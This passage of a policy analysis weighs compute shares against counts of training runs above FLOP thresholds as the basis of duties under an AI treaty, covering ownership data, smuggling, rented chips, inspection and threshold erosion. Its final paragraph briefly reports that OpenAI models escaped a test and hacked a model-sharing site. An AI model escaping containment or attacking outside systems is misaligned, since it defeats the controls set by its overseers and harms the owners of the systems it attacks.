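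Ownership is concentrated as well. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its data covers chips from five makers: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. A treaty body could build most of its count from these makers' sales records and the asset records of about a dozen large buyers, then check those records through inspections. Anyone hiding a large stock would also have to hide its power supply. A stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need a data centre of about 100 megawatts, by the conversion Koopmanschap and Barten use.

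Cheating would still be possible. Smugglers can move chips in small lots, and a government that makes its own chips may refuse to disclose its factories' production records. Sastry and colleagues list "decoupling" among the risks of governing compute. If controls push states to build separate supply chains, the concentration that makes chips easy to count will disappear. A modest duty to report and pay gives a government less reason to build its own supply chain than a limit on how many chips it may own.

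### Choices inside a share

To calculate each state's share, negotiators would have to settle what counts as AI compute and whose it is. They would first have to choose between counting all the chips in use on some date (the stock) and counting the chips added each year. The stock is a better guide to what a state can do now, but additions are easier to check against sales records because nobody has to track which old chips their owners have scrapped or resold.

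Fast growth brings the two measures closer together. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the chips at the end of the year were new. If nobody retired any chips, a state's share at the end of the year was

s_end = 1/3 × s_start + 2/3 × a

where a is its share of the year's additions. Suppose State E begins with 15% of the stock and buys 7.5% of the new chips, while State F begins with 3% and buys 15%. They finish with 10% and 11% of the stock. Negotiators who used additions would give F twice E's weight, and those who used the stock would treat them as near equals.

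Chips may also sit uninstalled for months after they are bought. Epoch AI put sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, but estimated that 16 million were running if installation took three months and 12 million if it took six. OpenAI's 1.7 million would be about 9% of the chips sold, 11% of the larger estimate of running chips and 14% of the smaller one. The effect on states' shares would usually be smaller, since every country has some chips waiting to be installed, but it would still matter to a state that had bought many chips before it had the electricity to run them.

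The next choice is which accelerators (chips built for AI work) to include. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale and non-AI computing from regulation, partly to protect privacy, and they use "AI chips" to mean data-centre chips. Including every accelerator would add game consoles and laptops and make the count impossible to verify. Too high a cutoff would leave out older chips that remain useful in large numbers and tempt manufacturers to design products just below it. Nvidia did this after the United States restricted exports to China in 2022, selling Chinese customers a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips.

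A state's share also depends on the unit used to measure compute. Epoch AI counts Amazon's Trainium2 as about two-thirds of an H100-equivalent and one of the chips in Nvidia's GB200 servers as about two and a half. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A treaty that measured agent capacity would therefore give more weight to states with the newest hardware.

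The rule for attributing compute to states probably matters most. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, whereas Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents and Google DeepMind used only about 1.6 million. When the owner and user are in different states, a rental contract for 200,000 H100-equivalents can shift one percent of a world total of 20 million from one state to the other, depending on the rule.

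Counting chips toward the state where they are located is the easiest rule to check, since inspectors can visit a building and compare its power supply with the declared number of chips. The host state is also the one that can cut off the chips' electricity. But a small state that hosted foreign data centres could have heavy duties and little say over how the chips are used. Similarly, the International Maritime Organization bases much of its members' dues on the tonnage of ships registered under their flags, so Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands are among its largest contributors, although the owners of most of those ships live elsewhere.

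An owner rule would track spending and match company accounts, which suits a financial duty. A user rule comes closest to measuring who gains power from the chips, but users are the hardest to identify. Epoch AI could only estimate that Google DeepMind's compute was between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. It is also unclear who counts as the user when a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers. Epoch AI includes this compute in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it, but excludes it from OpenAI's because OpenAI did not pay for it in 2025. Such decisions can change a developer's total by 10% to 25%.

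For inspections and chip registries, counting chips by location seems the right default, because the state where the chips are has to let the inspectors in. A treaty could use a different rule for financial duties, as long as it applied each rule to every state. If governments could choose their own rule, some chips would count twice and others not at all.

### Shares in other treaties

Diplomats already use shares in treaties on other subjects. Article 21 of the Paris Agreement on climate change set the treaty to enter into force 30 days after it had been joined by at least 55 parties that accounted for at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Neither a few large emitters nor many small ones could therefore bring it into force alone. Negotiators also avoided continuing disputes over data by fixing the emissions figures as of the date of adoption. On those figures, China had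 about 20% of emissions and the United States about 18%. The two joined on the same day in September 2016, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November, less than a year after its adoption.

A share condition can also give one state a veto. The Kyoto Protocol required ratification by industrialised countries that together produced 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, with about 36%, decided not to ratify, so the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which had about 17%. It entered into force only in February 2005, after Russia had ratified. If an AI treaty copied the 55% condition, any state with more than 45% of the world's compute could block it, and outside estimates put the United States well above that. Negotiators might accept this veto, since a treaty without the largest holder of chips would achieve little, but they should be aware of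 it before they write the clause.

In the Paris Agreement, the share determines when the treaty starts, but not how much each party must do. The United Nations scale of assessments, which divides the organisation's regular budget among its members, is a closer model. The General Assembly revises the scale every three years, starting from each member's gross national income, averaged over three and six years, and making allowances for heavy debt and low income per head. No state pays less than 0.001% or more than 22%, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01% each. For 2025 to 2027 the United States pays the full 22% and China about 20%.

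For an AI treaty, a floor of 0.001% would give every member some stake in the inspectorate for only $2,000 on a budget of $200 million. The ceiling would have a much larger effect, because compute is more concentrated than income. Suppose one state holds 60% of the world's compute and all states join. Without a ceiling it would pay $120 million. With a ceiling of 22% it would pay $44 million, and the other states would have to cover $156 million instead of $80 million, so each would pay almost twice what its share of compute implied. Governments adopted the UN ceiling partly so that the organisation would not depend too heavily on one contributor. The same reason would apply to AI inspectors, but the states with fewer chips would have to pay for that independence.

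The UN's averaging of national income would work poorly for compute. It protects members from sudden changes in income, but a six-year average of compute would mostly reflect older chips that make up little of a state's current total. A treaty body would need new figures every year.

The United Nations assesses members on their ability to pay, and states have accepted a link between income and dues for decades. Nobody has yet persuaded governments that holding AI chips should create a comparable obligation. The usual argument would be that states with the most compute gain the most from AI and create the most work for inspectors. The second claim is stronger, because an inspectorate that has to visit data centres will spend most of its time and money where the data centres are.

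### Advertising systems and other harmless services

The main objection to a share count is that it gives every chip equal weight, however risky its use. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and outside estimates suggest that in the middle of that year it used about half of its capacity to select advertisements and posts for users of services such as Instagram. On those figures, this work took up about 5% of the world's AI compute. Google also uses part of its stock for recommendations, and rents out another part to customers whose work may be anything from translation to medical imaging. If duties grew with a state's share, a country could face more inspections and larger payments because of compute used to recommend videos.

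Most of these chips, however, are general-purpose. Processors that rank posts today can later train a language model, often after little more than a software change and a decision by management. Meta turned sharply toward frontier AI in late 2025, after promising its new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". Data centres can change tenants just as quickly. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its rival Anthropic. At half of peak speed, that many chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about eight days. Both examples involve American companies acting for commercial reasons, but a government that secretly ordered a change of use would have no reason to move more slowly.

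Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium in an appendix. Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of material in civilian power programmes because somebody could divert it, without accusing the operators of building bombs. On this view, a state's total should include an advertising company's chips because somebody could divert them too.

The reply justifies requiring states to register chips, allow inspections and explain large changes of use, since these duties help show whether anyone has diverted the chips. It does not justify capping a state's purchases, or making the state test models for dangerous abilities when its companies have no such models. It is also weaker for chips designed for one job. Meta makes its own processors for recommendations, and some accelerators have too little memory, or connections that are too slow, to be much use in training a large model.

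Negotiators could meet part of the objection by discounting compute that is verified to have a harmless use. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how companies might prove what their chips are doing, although they aim to verify a slowdown in AI development. A company would log each job's chip-hours, user and chip type, then sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that do not. It might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group, and an outside auditor would check them. A treaty body could then count the chips in the second group at, say, half their weight.

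Dean and Larsen find it hard to define capabilities research precisely, and they warn that companies could misclassify work or move it to computers outside the audit. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown against determined cheating, but argue that further measures could hold the error to about 6%. Those measures would burden even an advertising firm that had never trained a frontier model, and governments would have good reason to fear that they would expose their companies' secrets. A discount would therefore work best if it were optional, so that a state could either open its data centres to auditors in return for a smaller share or accept the full count.

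A second weakness of a share count, which no discount can fix, is that some dangerous systems need very little compute. Sastry and colleagues list narrow, low-compute models with dangerous capabilities among the limits of compute governance. A state with a tiny share might train a model on biological sequences that could help someone design a pathogen. The revoked American order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for such models, and a treaty that used shares would need a similar rule.

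## What the two counts say about the same countries

Public data allow only a rough version of both counts for real states. For training runs, Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. For shares, it maintains three datasets, which cover AI chip deliveries to each country, publicly known large clusters, and the companies that own the chips.

| Measure | United States | China | All other states |
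|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of at least 10^25 FLOP, to mid-2025 | 26 | 4 | 3 |
| Runs of at least 10^26 FLOP, to mid-2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| AI compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Performance of known clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| AI compute owned, end of 2025 | at least 74% | just over 5% | at most 21% |

The French company Mistral carried out two of the three runs in the last column, and the Saudi oil company Aramco carried out the third. The delivery shares come from an October 2026 estimate on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. The American ownership figure is the 71% of the world's compute that the five largest owners hold plus roughly 3% that xAI holds. Including smaller American owners would raise it.

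At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the two counts give similar ratios between the two leading states. The United States has 6.5 times as many training runs as China and about seven times as much delivered compute. At 10^26 FLOP, the two counts give very different results. A treaty that counted runs above that threshold in mid-2025 would have given duties only to the United States, and it is hard to see why an American government would have signed it.

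### How far to trust the list of runs

The researchers began with developers that had enough hardware for very large runs: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and the Chinese company ByteDance. They then looked for other strong models on benchmarks and leaderboards, including two Chinese ones, and among the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Where a developer had published enough detail, they calculated a model's training compute directly. Otherwise they mostly inferred it from test scores. For each of several benchmarks, they fitted a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute they knew, and read off the compute that matched the model's score. They then took the median of these estimates.

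Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times too high. Qwen-2.5 72B, another Chinese model, took 7.9×10^24 FLOP, but the method put it at 1.5×10^25, which would have wrongly counted it as a qualifying run for China. The estimates for all three Chinese models in the test were too high. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a plausible explanation is that the method overestimates compute for developers that get better scores with less of it. A treaty body that relied on test scores could therefore assign a state extra duties because its developers were efficient.

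Only nine of the 33 entries are labelled "high-precision". Fourteen are "low-precision" and ten are "speculative", and eight of the speculative ones have no figure. They include OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are on the list because they perform well and their developers had enough chips. None of the nine high-precision models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Three were Chinese, because ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu (the developer of the GLM models) had disclosed enough for a direct calculation. So an outsider relying on public evidence can be more certain about China's four runs than about most of America's 26.

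The two entries above 10^26 FLOP are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5×10^26. The Claude Opus 4 figure is speculative, with a probable range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26. If the true figure is below 10^26, the whole world had only one such run by mid-2025. But OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is listed at 6.4×10^25, and if that estimate is 2.2 times too low, the true figure is 1.4×10^26. The American count above 10^26 could therefore be one, two or three, even before considering the models that have no figure.

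The smaller states' entries are just above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Aramco's model and the first of Mistral's two listed models are both at 1.1×10^25 FLOP. The researchers estimated Mistral's figure by dividing the known training cost by a French cloud company's rental price, which is a reasonable but imprecise method. If both estimates were 15% too high, Saudi Arabia would drop out of the count and France would have one run instead of two. The European Commission allows developers a 30% margin of error in their own estimates.

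Another 22 models probably fell below 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they exceeded it. They include the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance. If all 22 were Chinese and had exceeded the threshold, China would have had 26 runs above it, the same as the United States. That is implausible, but a verifier using only public information could not disprove it.

The American total also depends on two rules that a treaty would have to write down. The first is whether to attribute a run to the parent company's home state or to the country where the developer has its headquarters. Google DeepMind, which produced six of the 26 models, is based in London but belongs to an American company. Attributing its models to Britain instead of the United States would reduce the American total from 26 to 20 and put Britain second, ahead of China, with six. The second rule is whether to count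 later versions of a model separately. The researchers did not do so for fine-tuned versions of the same base model, but they listed o1 and o3 separately while noting that both were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. Under the European Commission's counting rules, the two might count as part of an earlier entry.

Finally, the list stops in mid-2025, when Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training, and it covers only models that their developers had disclosed. A list for late 2026 would certainly be longer. It is harder to guess whether it would include a Chinese run above 10^26, because Anthropic has disclosed that most of its own 2026 models stayed below that line. The count of zero for China applies to mid-2025 and doesn't show whether China has had such a run since.

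### Why China's share ranges from 5% to 22%

The American share moves by only a few points between Epoch AI's datasets. China's depends heavily on what one measures.

| China's share | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips |
| Close to 9% | The same, plus the median estimate of smuggled chips |
| About 10% | Compute delivered to China since 2022, including chips made there |
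| 15% | Performance of known clusters in May 2025 |
| 18% | Number of AI chips, whatever their speed |
| About 22% | Electrical capacity of all data centres, end of 2026 |

The lowest figure is from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which starts with chipmakers' sales and divides the chips among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch could identify many Chinese purchases by the type of chip, because nearly all of Huawei's Ascend chips went to Chinese buyers, as did nearly all of the H800s and H20s that Nvidia made to comply with American export controls. Every step used uncertain inputs, so Epoch ran the calculation many times with different values and published the median.

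This method leaves out several things that would raise China's share. It doesn't count smuggled chips, and it excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad because Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. The sales data cover only five chipmakers, and only Nvidia's figures go back to 2022. Huawei is the only Chinese maker among the five, so the total excludes chips from other Chinese makers.

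The 10% figure is based on customs records. Almost all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan, the step that turns a finished piece of silicon into a usable component, so researchers can track exports from there. Chips that Huawei makes and sells in China don't appear in those records, so the estimate uses production data for them. These chips add relatively little. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

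*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same estimate, puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number. The average chip in China thus has a little over half the computing power of the average chip worldwide, because Chinese buyers rely on weaker chips and export controls keep the best ones out. The report puts the American share of compute added in the first half of 2026 at 78%. A treaty based on yearly additions would therefore give the United States more weight, and everyone else less, than one based on total installed compute.

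Epoch AI's cluster data, assembled by looking for individual sites, put China's share at 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds in a staff analysis, since they include only verified systems and little is known about the rest. Yet this lower bound is higher than the other estimates of China's total share. Part of the difference is due to the estimates' dates, since China's share has been falling. The rest is probably because a search for known clusters covers only part of the world's chips, and China's share of that part need not match its share of the whole.

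Electrical capacity gives the highest figure and is the least suitable for a treaty. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put American data centres at 56 gigawatts for the end of 2026, Chinese ones at over 24, and the rest of the world's at about 31. That gives China 22% and the United States only half. But most of the world's data centres also store files and run ordinary software, and electrical capacity doesn't measure how much computing a chip does per watt. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi also found that published estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of 15, so even the Chinese figure is doubtful.

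Commentators don't always say which of these figures they are using. In late October 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) put US compute at nine times China's. Two weeks later, Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay from the Hoover Institution, put it at seven times. The table above could support a ratio of five (clusters), seven (deliveries) or fourteen (ownership). If negotiators wrote "share of world compute" into a treaty and left the definition for later, the ratio between the two most important parties could vary nearly threefold depending on the definition chosen.

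### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the largest gap in the ownership data. Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The researchers used two approaches to reach this range.

On the supply side, they collected indictments and press investigations about chips diverted from legitimate channels, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that came from one case, in which prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. The researchers then lowered the total for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, and raised it for undetected smuggling. That last adjustment accounts for most of the uncertainty. They thought anywhere from 10% to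 80% of smuggling could have come to light, and a rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%.

For the demand-side estimate, they multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each handled, then added an allowance for buyers who didn't use a middleman. The median was about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the supply side. The two totals should match because every smuggled chip leaves one market and enters the other, and they are close enough to be reassuring. However, the two methods are not fully independent because both used some of the same press reports.

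Other estimates are compatible with this one, mostly because they are also very wide. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At 10 megawatts per 10,000, that would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, near the top of the earlier range, although they were writing almost a year after the period that range covers.

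Uncertainty about smuggling affects a share count less than the range of estimates suggests. The smuggling estimates differ by a factor of more than five, but China's total differs only by a factor of two, because Chinese companies openly acquired just over a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adding the lowest smuggling estimate raises China's share of a world total of 20 million to about 7%, while the median raises it to close to 9% and the highest to about 13%. The American share barely changes, since the smuggled chips mostly came from stocks that the ownership data place outside the United States.

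Countries that the chips pass through have the opposite problem, because their records may include hardware that has left. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents if all of it were spent on AI servers.

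Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how this could distort a national figure. By late 2025 it had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would come to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, or half a percent of the world total. Nobody has proved that they went to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, reports that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have Chinese ties, so even the chips still at its sites are hard to assign under a rule that counts chips by owner.

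### Rented chips

A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips without smuggling them by renting chips in another country over the internet. American rules generally allowed this when Epoch AI wrote about smuggling in April 2026. Counts of Chinese compute by location or owner do not include these chips.

*China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a contract whose chips could count toward Norway, Britain, Singapore or China, depending on the attribution rule. The chips were in a Norwegian data centre and belonged to Nscale, a British cloud company. The customer was Spring, a Singapore-registered subsidiary of China's ByteDance. Nscale's filings for an American stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, although Spring had brought in 73% of Nscale's 2025 revenue. A treaty body that relied on company accounts to identify users would have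 traced the chips only as far as Singapore.

This contract is tiny. Its two thousand B200s equal about 5,000 H100s, and China would need forty such contracts to raise its share by one percentage point. The total amount of Chinese renting is what matters, but there is little public evidence about it. In August 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that an American agency was still mapping the practice, after Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, had drawn attention to it. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that in November Nvidia began requiring its overseas cloud partners to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers. A company does not usually set a quota like that unless some partners are well below it.

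The quota gives a rough upper limit on how much compute Chinese companies rent outside the United States and China. About 18% of delivered compute has gone to those other countries. If Chinese companies rented 49% of it, they would use almost another 9% of the world's compute, and China's share by use would be about 19% instead of 10%. The real figure is probably far lower, since much of that hardware belongs to firms and governments that do not rent it out, but chips rented inside the United States would add to it.

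Renting also complicates the count of runs. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the results home. Under the rule that assigns a run to its developer's home state, any qualifying run would count as China's, although the evidence would be in Malaysia.

### Where the two counts disagree

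The two counts differ most on China, which had no counted training runs above 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, though it was a clear, distant second in compute. The Hoover essay puts Chinese developers six to nine months behind the American frontier. If that is right, a treaty that gave China no duties would leave out a state that can reach dangerous capabilities less than a year after the first one does. The share count reflects this better, but it may also understate China's position, since China's lag is much smaller than a tenth of the compute would suggest.

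France, by contrast, had two of the 33 runs, but Epoch AI lists it with Germany and Japan among the older supercomputing powers that now play a marginal part in AI clusters. Suppose the members of a treaty divided a $200 million inspection budget in proportion to runs above 10^25. The United States would pay about $158 million, China $24 million, France $12 million and Saudi Arabia $6 million, while Germany, Japan, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates would pay nothing. If the threshold were 10^26, the United States would pay the whole budget. If the members divided the budget by delivered compute instead, the United States would pay $144 million, China $20 million and all the other states together $36 million. France would pay $2 million if it had 1% of the compute.

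The choice between the two counts would matter most for host countries. Malaysia has no training run on the list, but Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $3.4 million in March 2023. The 86,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia could find would alone make up 0.4% of the world's compute if they were all H100s, and about 1% if they were as new as the missing ones. An inspectorate that counted only runs would have no reason to visit Malaysia, even though it should be one of the first countries inspected.

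The Gulf states may soon be a more extreme case. The largest planned campus, in Abu Dhabi, would have 5 gigawatts of power, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by 2030. That is about as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. If the world's stock doubled every year, it would reach 640 million by the end of 2030, and the campus would hold about 3% of it. At the current, faster growth rate, its share would be smaller, and plans on this scale often slip. The expected users are mostly American companies and G42, an Emirati firm. The whole campus would count toward the Emirates if compute were assigned by location, but much of it would count as American if compute were assigned by use.

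Saudi Arabia and France could both go from having training runs but few chips to having many chips as well. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain plans up to 500 megawatts of data center capacity, starting with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A planned 1-gigawatt site in France, backed by Emirati money and with Mistral among its intended users, would hold about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. These projects would change both countries' shares of total AI compute years before anyone knew whether they had led to a frontier run.

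### What an inspector could check

Compute shares are easier to check from outside, as long as the treaty counts chips by location. A verifier could compare the makers' sales records, each site's power supply, Taiwan's export data, and the importing country's customs data, and a state that wanted to hide chips would have to make all four agree. The Malaysian discrepancy was discovered because the importer's records did not match the exporter's, and Nvidia found the gap at Megaspeed's sites by visiting them and counting the chips. Inspectors with treaty rights could routinely compare trade records and count chips on site.

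Domestic chip production is one weak point of this system, because those chips never pass through customs. Another is that counting chips by user would require every cloud company to establish who ultimately controls its customers. Nscale's public filings did not reveal this about its largest customer.

A training run leaves much less evidence, and the developer holds most of the records an inspector would need to calculate its compute. Of the 33 models, only Inflection-2 is on the list because its developer announced the total. That total was exactly 10^25 FLOP, so a small rounding could have put it on either side of the threshold. A treaty could require developers to open their records, which would reduce the error from a factor of 2.2 to about the 30% that the European Commission accepts. That would be accurate enough for runs that developers declare, except those very close to the threshold.

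Undeclared runs are hard to detect because nothing crosses a border when a developer trains a model, and a busy data centre draws similar power whether it is training or serving customers. An inspector would first have to know that the chips were there, and then ask what they had been doing. It therefore makes sense to register chips before counting runs, because the register is useful on its own and a count of runs is hard to trust without it.

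## How a fixed threshold loses its meaning over time

Even if inspectors could calculate the compute of every training run exactly, a count of runs above 10^26 FLOP would mean something different in 2030 from what it meant in 2023, when President Biden's order introduced the number. Developers buy more and faster chips every year, so a run that was exceptional when negotiators chose the threshold later becomes ordinary. That is a reason to keep raising the threshold. But developers also learn to get the same abilities out of less compute, so a run well below the threshold can produce a model that would worry every government. That is a reason to lower it. Both changes cause threshold erosion, the gradual loss of a fixed threshold's ability to pick out the most capable models.

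### Too many models cross the line

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP developers will have released by the end of 2028. They forecast the total compute available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes, rather than extending a curve of past model counts.

They used two estimates of how fast that compute was growing. A database of about 300 notable models from 2017 to 2023 implied growth of 6.3-fold a year, while a separate analysis of chip supply put it at 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced an average of 4.1-fold, and added random variation around it. They then assumed that 40% of the compute would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and inference.

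To divide the training compute among models, they relied on a pattern that had held since 2017. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one took 90% of the training compute, and models in the next tenfold range took 8.6%. A range of sizes that is ten times higher therefore receives about ten times as much compute. Each model in it also needs about ten times as much, so every tenfold range contains roughly the same number of models. If the pattern held exactly, the number of models released in a year above a threshold T would be

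n = (1/S) × ln(M/T)

where M is the compute of the year's largest run, S is the share of the year's training compute which that run takes, and ln is the natural logarithm. With S at 15% and M at 4.6×10^26 FLOP, the estimate for xAI's Grok-3, about 10 models a year pass 10^26. If the largest run then grows 4.5-fold a year, in line with the trend that Kumar and Manning cite, the yearly number rises by 10 each time, to 20, 30 and 40. After four years the total is 100.

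Kumar and Manning's full forecast allows for uncertainty in all these inputs. With 90% confidence, they expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Above 10^26 they expect between 45 and 148, with a median of 81. They regard the medians as closer to lower bounds, because the database favours famous models and misses many smaller ones. They also warn that domestic regulators will not have to deal with all of these models, since the EU, for example, has no power over a model that a Chinese company trains and offers only in China. Inspectors under a treaty with worldwide membership would face something closer to the full number.

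Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first estimates the future compute of the largest training run from the money invested in hardware, the computing power per dollar, and the length of the run. It then projects the number of notable models per year and spreads their compute out below that of the largest run, following the historical distribution since 2010. It calculates three scenarios.

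| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models a year near the largest run, 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

A model is "near" the largest run here if training it took more than a tenth as much compute. The researchers first assumed even more investment in the median and aggressive scenarios, but lowered the figure when they found that the training runs would together need an unreasonable amount of electricity.

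If the median count grows at a steady rate from 30 to 235, it reaches about 120 at the end of 2028. That is above Kumar and Manning's median but well inside their range. Both forecasts draw on the same Epoch AI database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

Hundreds of qualifying models mean a lot of work for a domestic regulator, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with it or raise their thresholds. A fixed threshold creates a further problem for a treaty meant to single out a few states, because it gradually stops distinguishing them from the rest. Suppose that the largest run in State G always takes 20 times as much compute as the largest run in State H. The compute used by both runs grows 4.5-fold a year, and each state's developers train ten models a year in every tenfold range of compute. With a threshold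 of 10^26 FLOP, the yearly counts of qualifying models would be as follows.

| Year | G's largest run | H's largest run | G's count | H's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 5×10^25 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 2×10^28 | 10^27 | 23 | 10 |
| 4 | 4×10^29 | 2×10^28 | 36 | 23 |

G's lead over H has not changed. But if the two states split the cost of an inspectorate in proportion to these counts, G would pay all of it at the start, 70% after two years and 61% after four. If the treaty instead imposed a duty on every state with at least one qualifying run, H would have that duty within six months.

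Whether this is a fault depends on the duty. If the duty is to test dangerous models, H should have it, since a model trained with 10^26 FLOP does not become safer because G has trained a larger one. If the count is supposed to measure each state's weight in AI, it has failed, and the remedy is to raise the threshold about as fast as the largest runs grow.

### Strong models stay below the line

Developers need less compute to reach a given ability as they find better training data, designs and methods. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP to reach takes 3.3×10^25 a year later and 1.1×10^25 after two years. Soon after that, the compute needed falls below the European threshold as well.

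There were signs of this before 2026. According to Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7, then one of its leading models, was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted in an analysis of California's SB 53 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's latest models were also below the law's threshold. Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models.

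The computer scientist Sara Hooker predicted in 2024 that compute thresholds would fail in this way. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, because developers kept finding other ways to improve their models. They could clean their data, fine-tune more carefully, distil a larger model into a smaller one, or let the finished model work on a problem for longer. Small models were already outperforming much larger ones that were only a year or two older. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

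The strongest evidence yet for this view is Anthropic's disclosure on 4 December 2026 that most of its models that year stayed below 10^26 FLOP. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), added that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, although he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reported that his co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same disclosure on X at almost the same time, and said that in many cases the models had used far less than 10^26 FLOP.

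McCandlish also drew conclusions for policy, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, so he thinks rules should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Anthropic had described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most other companies, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. This makes the recommendation more persuasive, since a company has little reason to invent an argument for regulating itself more heavily than its rivals.

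McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, apparently drawing on California's recent review of its AI safety rules. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own models escaped from a test and hacked the model-sharing site, and that the company then asked California to strengthen a law it had opposed.

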